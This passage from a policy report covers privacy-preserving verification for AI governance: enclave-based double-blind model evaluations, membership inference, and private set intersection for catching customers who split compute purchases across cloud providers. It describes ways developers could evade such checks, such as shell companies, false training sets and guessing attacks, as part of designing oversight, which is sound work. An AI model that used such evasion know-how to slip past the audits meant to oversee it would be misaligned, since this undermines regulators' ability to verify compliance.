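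The Merkle proofs for three million checks would come to only about 3 GB. Most of the computation would go into making the record trustworthy. If every check also required a zero-knowledge proof, then at the speeds Xia and colleagues report for fine-tuning steps, 3,000 checks would take one GPU roughly 100 to 210 hours, and three million would take it 12 to 24 years.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner and can attest which code it ran. Two parties can agree on a program, then each load secret data into the enclave. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested this arrangement for evaluating a model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial.

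Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied the test questions. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, a small public language model from 2019, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and questions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and could check through an attestation service that the enclave was running the software they expected. The model and questions went to the enclave only after these steps, over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the evaluation, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

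Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues report that preparing and approving the evaluation took only 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the model and questions, run the code and return the results. The trial used a tiny model and five questions, so neither time can be used to predict how fast the method would be at scale. The trial did show that two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement.

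Secrecy in the 2024 trial was incomplete. Anthropic could not see the questions, but it could read the evaluation code, much as EleutherAI could read the search program in the training-data demonstration. The researcher could see the model's architecture. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect real secrets.

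In a second set of trials, announced in August 2026, outside evaluators tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on confidential questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. AVERI's questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), and covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations that use PySyft, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

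These trials tested models, but an enclave could also compare a training set with an auditor's list. Its certificate would show that the agreed program had produced the result from the data in the enclave. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such a guarantee does not make the data correct. A developer could load a false training set and still obtain a valid certificate.

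To close this gap, the training would have to run inside enclaves that recorded a hash of the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* discusses chips that could attest to their inputs and outputs, but notes that existing hardware lacks the necessary firmware. Trask and colleagues report that a single GPU loses less than 5% of its speed in enclave mode, but warn that large clusters create new ways for secrets to leak, such as through the timing of messages between GPUs.

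### When an enclave can replace PSI

If both parties trust the enclave, they may not need PSI. An enclave can run any comparison they agree on, including fuzzy matching, which is very slow in cryptographic protocols, and search by meaning, which PSI cannot do. It can also apply a threshold to the matches and release only "yes" or "no", so that neither party learns which shingles matched. For an audit within one country, using a cloud provider that both parties already use, an enclave seems more practical than PSI.

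PSI is attractive because its secrecy rests on mathematics, so the parties don't have to trust a chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves, and a flaw in this one could expose the auditor's whole list of hazardous documents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that, for international use, a government may not want to rely on a rival country's supply chain, and a handful of companies control the designs. PSI has weaknesses too, and quantum computers could break elliptic-curve protocols, for example, but a party can choose a protocol whose assumptions it accepts and inspect the code.

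The two methods can also work together. The developer could run its side of PSI inside an enclave that attests to the program and to the hash of the data it loaded. If someone broke the enclave, PSI would still protect the auditor's list, because the list never enters the enclave in readable form. The auditor would lose only the assurance about the developer's input.

### Tests on the finished model

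Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data by studying the model's behaviour. One common sign is that the model predicts the text unusually well. The test needs no list from the developer, so it can check the PSI result. If PSI finds no match for a document but the model can complete long passages of it, the auditor has good reason to ask what else the model trained on.

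A negative result from membership inference is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because a model can train on a document without becoming noticeably better at predicting it, especially if the document appeared once among billions. A positive result can also mislead, because the text may be full of stock phrases or the model may have seen long quotations from it elsewhere. Membership inference can therefore raise suspicion that a model trained on a document, but it cannot prove that the document was absent from the training data.

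The developer could also give the auditor a different model from the one it trained. To address this, Liang and colleagues' system has the developer commit to the model's weights before the auditor reveals any text, and then prove how well those weights predict the text. For passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the auditor has to show the text to the developer, so it can't keep its list secret. An enclave like the one in the 2026 trials could run the same test without revealing the text.

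### Use in international agreements

Governments checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement would face the same problem, with more at stake and less trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment, which could be used, for example, to confirm that states deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks.

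*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using a trusted AI system for a purpose similar to that of PSI. The system would examine sensitive data and release only a harmless conclusion. The paper estimates that such a system could be ready in one to four years. But it warns that models capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that they would need to resist manipulation.

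PSI would have a narrower use in such agreements. Two states might agree to keep certain material out of training data while each refused to show the other its list of that material. They would first need a reliable record of the data in use. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to get it, in which devices on the network capture evidence and inspectors check random samples of committed records in a facility with no outside connections. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback, if they mature. Inspectors in a facility that both states trusted could also compare the lists directly, so PSI would be most useful to states that could not agree on such a facility.

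## Comparing customer lists across compute providers

Many AI developers rent the computing power they use for training, and the companies that rent it out know how much each customer has bought. Governments could find large training runs through know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require providers to identify their customers and keep records of them. If the rules apply only above a set amount of computing, a customer can avoid them by splitting its purchases among several providers, because no provider can see what the others have sold. Bank customers did much the same when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day. They spread large sums over several accounts or days, a practice known as structuring. PSI could help compute providers find the customers they have in common without exchanging their full lists.

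### Proposals for KYC and record sharing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a US scheme in which compute providers would check customers whose computing exceeds a threshold. The threshold would start at roughly the amount of computing used for the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, and the government would revise it regularly. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total operations without looking at its code or data. For each customer above the threshold, they would verify the company and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least 25% of it), ask what the computing was for, and report high-risk cases to the Commerce Department. They would also monitor customers approaching the threshold, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of it.

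Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch customers who split purchases across them. They mention PSI once, as a technique that could support this, but don't describe a procedure. They also warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and recommend that the authorities publish guidance.

Seferis and Fist (2026) work out the detection in more detail in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, though they don't mention PSI. They assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, and that these providers know their customers and share records of large workloads with each other or with a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of legal names.

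In their method, each provider first flags workloads that could be training, based on total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. They suggest flagging anything above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. The second step is to add up each customer's flagged workloads, including those that ran one after another and those that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data. A customer whose total crosses the legal threshold gets an inspection.

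Customer identifiers alone give little secrecy. Providers must all use the same identifier for a given company, or nobody can add up its purchases. But if they derive that identifier from the company's name by a shared rule, any provider can test guesses about a rival's customers, as with plain hashes.

### US rules in late 2026

The United States appears to have no general rule in force that requires cloud providers to identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed one in January 2024. The rule would have required US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report certain foreign training runs to the department (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The consultation closed that April. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement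 AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as "processing consultation", and no final rule seems to have followed.

Under its export controls on chips, the US government had long held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion. A bill to extend the controls to such rentals passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was still awaiting a Senate vote in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

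The department acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect ownership.

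The new rule does not seem to solve the problem of split purchases. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are networked to work as one. A customer that rented from three unconnected companies could apparently stay below the limit at each.

### What each kind of PSI reveals

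Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and two customers, Northlake and Brightwell, each buy from more than one of three providers, A, B and C. Northlake has bought 4 × 10^25 operations from each provider, or 1.2 × 10^26 in all. Brightwell has bought 2 × 10^25 from A and 1 × 10^25 from B. Northlake is over the threshold, but each provider sees purchases equal to only 40% of the threshold, which would not trigger even the first of Egan and Heim's warnings.

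| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| PSI between A and B | Northlake and Brightwell |
| PSI between A and C, or B and C | Northlake |
| Over-threshold PSI, at least two providers | Northlake and Brightwell |
| Over-threshold PSI, at least three providers | Northlake |
| PSI-sum between A and B, for both providers' sales | Two shared customers with 1.1 × 10^26 operations between them |
| Labelled PSI, with A querying B and C | Northlake 1.2 × 10^26, Brightwell 3 × 10^25, once A adds its own sales |
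| General secure computation | Northlake is over the threshold |

PSI-sum gives one total for all the shared customers, as when a shop and an ad seller total up purchases. It combines the Diffie-Hellman protocol with a form of encryption that lets anyone add up encrypted numbers without reading them. Provider B shuffles provider A's blinded names, so A cannot tell which of its customers matched, and attaches an encrypted sales figure to each of its own blinded names. A finds the names that appear in both sets, adds up their encrypted figures and sends the sum to B, which decrypts it.

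The total is of little use here because a hundred small customers could produce the same total as one large one. A and B together have sold 1.1 × 10^26 operations to their shared customers. That would be a breach if a single customer had bought them all, but Northlake bought 8 × 10^25 and Brightwell bought 3 × 10^25.

Labelled PSI returns a piece of data with each match. In the Diffie-Hellman protocol, the client obtains H(y)^k for each of its own items y. The server can encrypt each sales figure with a key derived from the corresponding H(x)^k, so the client can decrypt the figures only for customers on both lists. Provider A can then calculate Northlake's total, but it also learns how much its rivals sold to each shared customer. That information would be very useful to a sales team, and a competition authority might well object to providers sharing it.

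General secure computation avoids this. The providers split each figure into random pieces that reveal nothing on their own, then follow a protocol that matches names, adds purchases and compares the totals with the threshold, using only the pieces. They can restrict the output to the names over the threshold, so nobody learns anything about Brightwell. This takes far more computation per item than ordinary PSI, but it should be manageable because lists of large customers are short.

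Even a correct total does not prove that a customer trained a model above the threshold. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total computing use can be two to four times what the training run uses, because of repeated experiments. Northlake's 1.2 × 10^26 operations might therefore include a training run of only 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25. Northlake might also have used the computing to serve a finished model to customers. Investigators would need the other records that Seferis and Fist use, such as those showing when the workloads ran and whether they exchanged data. The providers must also agree on the period over which to add up a customer's use. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish training within about 18 months, so a window of that length seems sensible.

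### How over-threshold PSI works

Over-threshold PSI often relies on secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that it can be recovered only when enough of them are combined. For a threshold of two, each customer's name defines a straight line through the origin, with a slope derived from a keyed hash of the name. Provider 1 sends an operator the line's height at position 1, provider 2 sends the line's height at position 2, and so on.

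If Northlake's slope is 5, provider 1 sends 5 and provider 2 sends 10. The operator doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which gives 0, so both numbers belong to the same line. If provider 2's number came from a customer with slope 7, it would be 14, and the result would be −4. The operator tells both providers which of their entries matched, and the providers look up the name. In practice the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime, so different names almost never match by chance.

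For a threshold of three, the line becomes a parabola through zero. Any two entries fit a parabola of this kind, so the operator cannot tell whether two providers share a customer. Three entries almost never fit one unless they all come from the same name.

The operator must not know the key, or it could test guessed names. The providers could share a key among themselves, but then any one of them could leak it to the operator. A separate key server could instead help them compute the hashes without seeing the names, using the blinding step of the Diffie-Hellman protocol.

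Most of the computation goes into checking combinations of entries from different providers. Ten providers form 45 pairs, so if each has 1,000 customers, a threshold of two takes 45 million checks. The same providers form 120 groups of three, so a threshold of three takes 120 billion. To reduce this, the providers can sort names into bins by their hash, so that the operator compares only entries in the same bin. With 200 bins, each padded to 20 entries per provider to hide how many are real, the checks fall to 3.6 million and 192 million. Each check takes a few multiplications, so an ordinary computer could finish either job within minutes.

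The providers could also run ordinary PSI between all 45 pairs, without an operator. At the speeds Angelou and colleagues measured in 2020, each comparison of two 1,000-name lists would take under a second of computing.

Choosing the threshold is harder than paying for the computation. Many companies use more than one cloud provider for ordinary reasons, and a threshold of two reveals all of them. A threshold of three protects companies that use only two providers, but it also misses a developer that buys 6 × 10^25 operations from each of two providers.

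### Names, owners and false records

Exact matching treats "Northlake AI Ltd" and "Northlake A.I. Limited" as different customers. Fuzzy PSI could catch such variants. It is much more practical here than for training data, because the method of Rausch and colleagues compares every pair of entries, and customer lists are short enough for that. No compute provider appears to have published a trial of exact or fuzzy matching.

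Registered identifiers are simpler to compare than names because they leave less room for spelling differences. Egan and Heim's list of details for providers to collect includes a tax number or its equivalent. But each subsidiary may have its own number, and a foreign company may give one provider its home-country number and another the number of its US branch.

Providers could also enter the identifiers of parent companies and beneficial owners. This would link two subsidiaries of the same group, but also unrelated start-ups if one fund owned a quarter of each. A single reseller's name may stand for hundreds of separate customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into who is renting from the reseller where relevant.

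All these remedies depend on accurate records. A developer trying to avoid the rules could use a separate shell company for each provider, each with a different named owner. PSI would then correctly report no match. A provider could also leave a valuable customer off its list, a form of input substitution. An authority could sign each company's identifier after checking its registration, much as in authorized PSI, but this would not reveal omissions. To find them, someone would have to compare the list with the provider's bills and power use.

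Customer lists are particularly vulnerable to guessing because few companies can afford 10^25 operations, and most of them are well known. A provider could enter every plausible name and learn most of a rival's large customers in a single run, so limiting the number of queries helps little. Over-threshold PSI is vulnerable too. A provider that enters a company it has never dealt with counts as one of the required holders, so a threshold of two is met if just one other provider lists that company.

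Secure computation on the totals has a similar weakness. A provider that falsely reported selling 9 × 10^25 operations to a company would learn from the result whether its rivals had sold that company at least another 10^25.

Customers could prevent most of this by signing a statement of their purchases for each provider, which the protocol would check before accepting an entry. But a customer splitting its purchases would have a strong incentive to sign under a different company name, so the signatures would mainly protect providers from each other. A neutral operator that sent the results only to a regulator would remove much of the incentive to guess, but the providers would have to trust the operator not to collude with one of them.

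### Public and secret watchlists

Checking customers against a government list usually does not require PSI. Egan and Heim suggest screening against the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions. Both lists are public, so a provider can download them and search its own records, using any fuzzy matching method it likes, without revealing anything.

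PSI is useful when the list is secret. An intelligence agency might not want to show its list of suspected front companies to a cloud provider's staff, and the provider might not want to hand over its full customer list. If the agency were the PSI client, the provider would not learn of a match and so could not refuse service, and the agency would have to follow up by other means.

If the provider were the client, it could act on a match at once, but it might also warn the customer, and it could enter guessed names to find out who was under suspicion. Whichever party was the client, a company put on a secret list by mistake would have no obvious way to object. Requiring a court to sign each name before the agency could enter it could limit the agency's searching for names without good reason.

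### Reporting to a regulator instead

The simplest way to add up purchases across providers is to have every provider send its records to one regulator, as the 2024 proposal would partly have done. An export rule of January 2026 already combines customer checks with reporting to the government for certain chips bound for China and Macau. According to the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that applicants must give the Commerce Department a list of intended remote users in certain countries.

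A regulator with the full records can recognise a misspelt name, trace a shell company's owners, ask what a workload was for and demand documents. It can also use Seferis and Fist's method as described, including the timings and data exchanges, which would be awkward inside a cryptographic protocol. Banking relies on a central authority of this kind, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which receives reports from banks and can investigate them. The history of bank reporting also suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that few banks complied between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce the rules, and that reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

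The main argument against central reporting is that it puts every record in one place. A thief or a careless official could expose which companies were buying large amounts of computing and from whom. Rivals and foreign governments would learn a lot about those companies' plans from such a leak. A later government could use the records in ways customers never agreed to. Foreign customers might also move to providers elsewhere, a risk that Egan and Heim see in any scheme the United States runs alone. With PSI or secure computation, most of these records would stay with the providers that already hold them.

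Central reporting seems better for providers in one country. There are few of them, and a regulator needs records only of their largest customers, so it can keep fairly little data. Reporting would have to start well below the legal threshold, however, or it would miss split purchases too. If antitrust authorities agreed, PSI could serve as a stopgap for providers that wanted to cooperate before a law required it. Seferis and Fist think such cooperation is possible.

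The case for PSI is stronger across borders. Seferis and Fist consider coordination between jurisdictions such as the United States, the European Union and China the main obstacle to sharing records, and a Chinese provider is unlikely to send its customer list to the US government. Each country could instead collect reports from its own providers, and the regulators could then run labelled PSI or another secure computation across their records. Each regulator could investigate a match under its own laws without seeing the rest of the other's customers.
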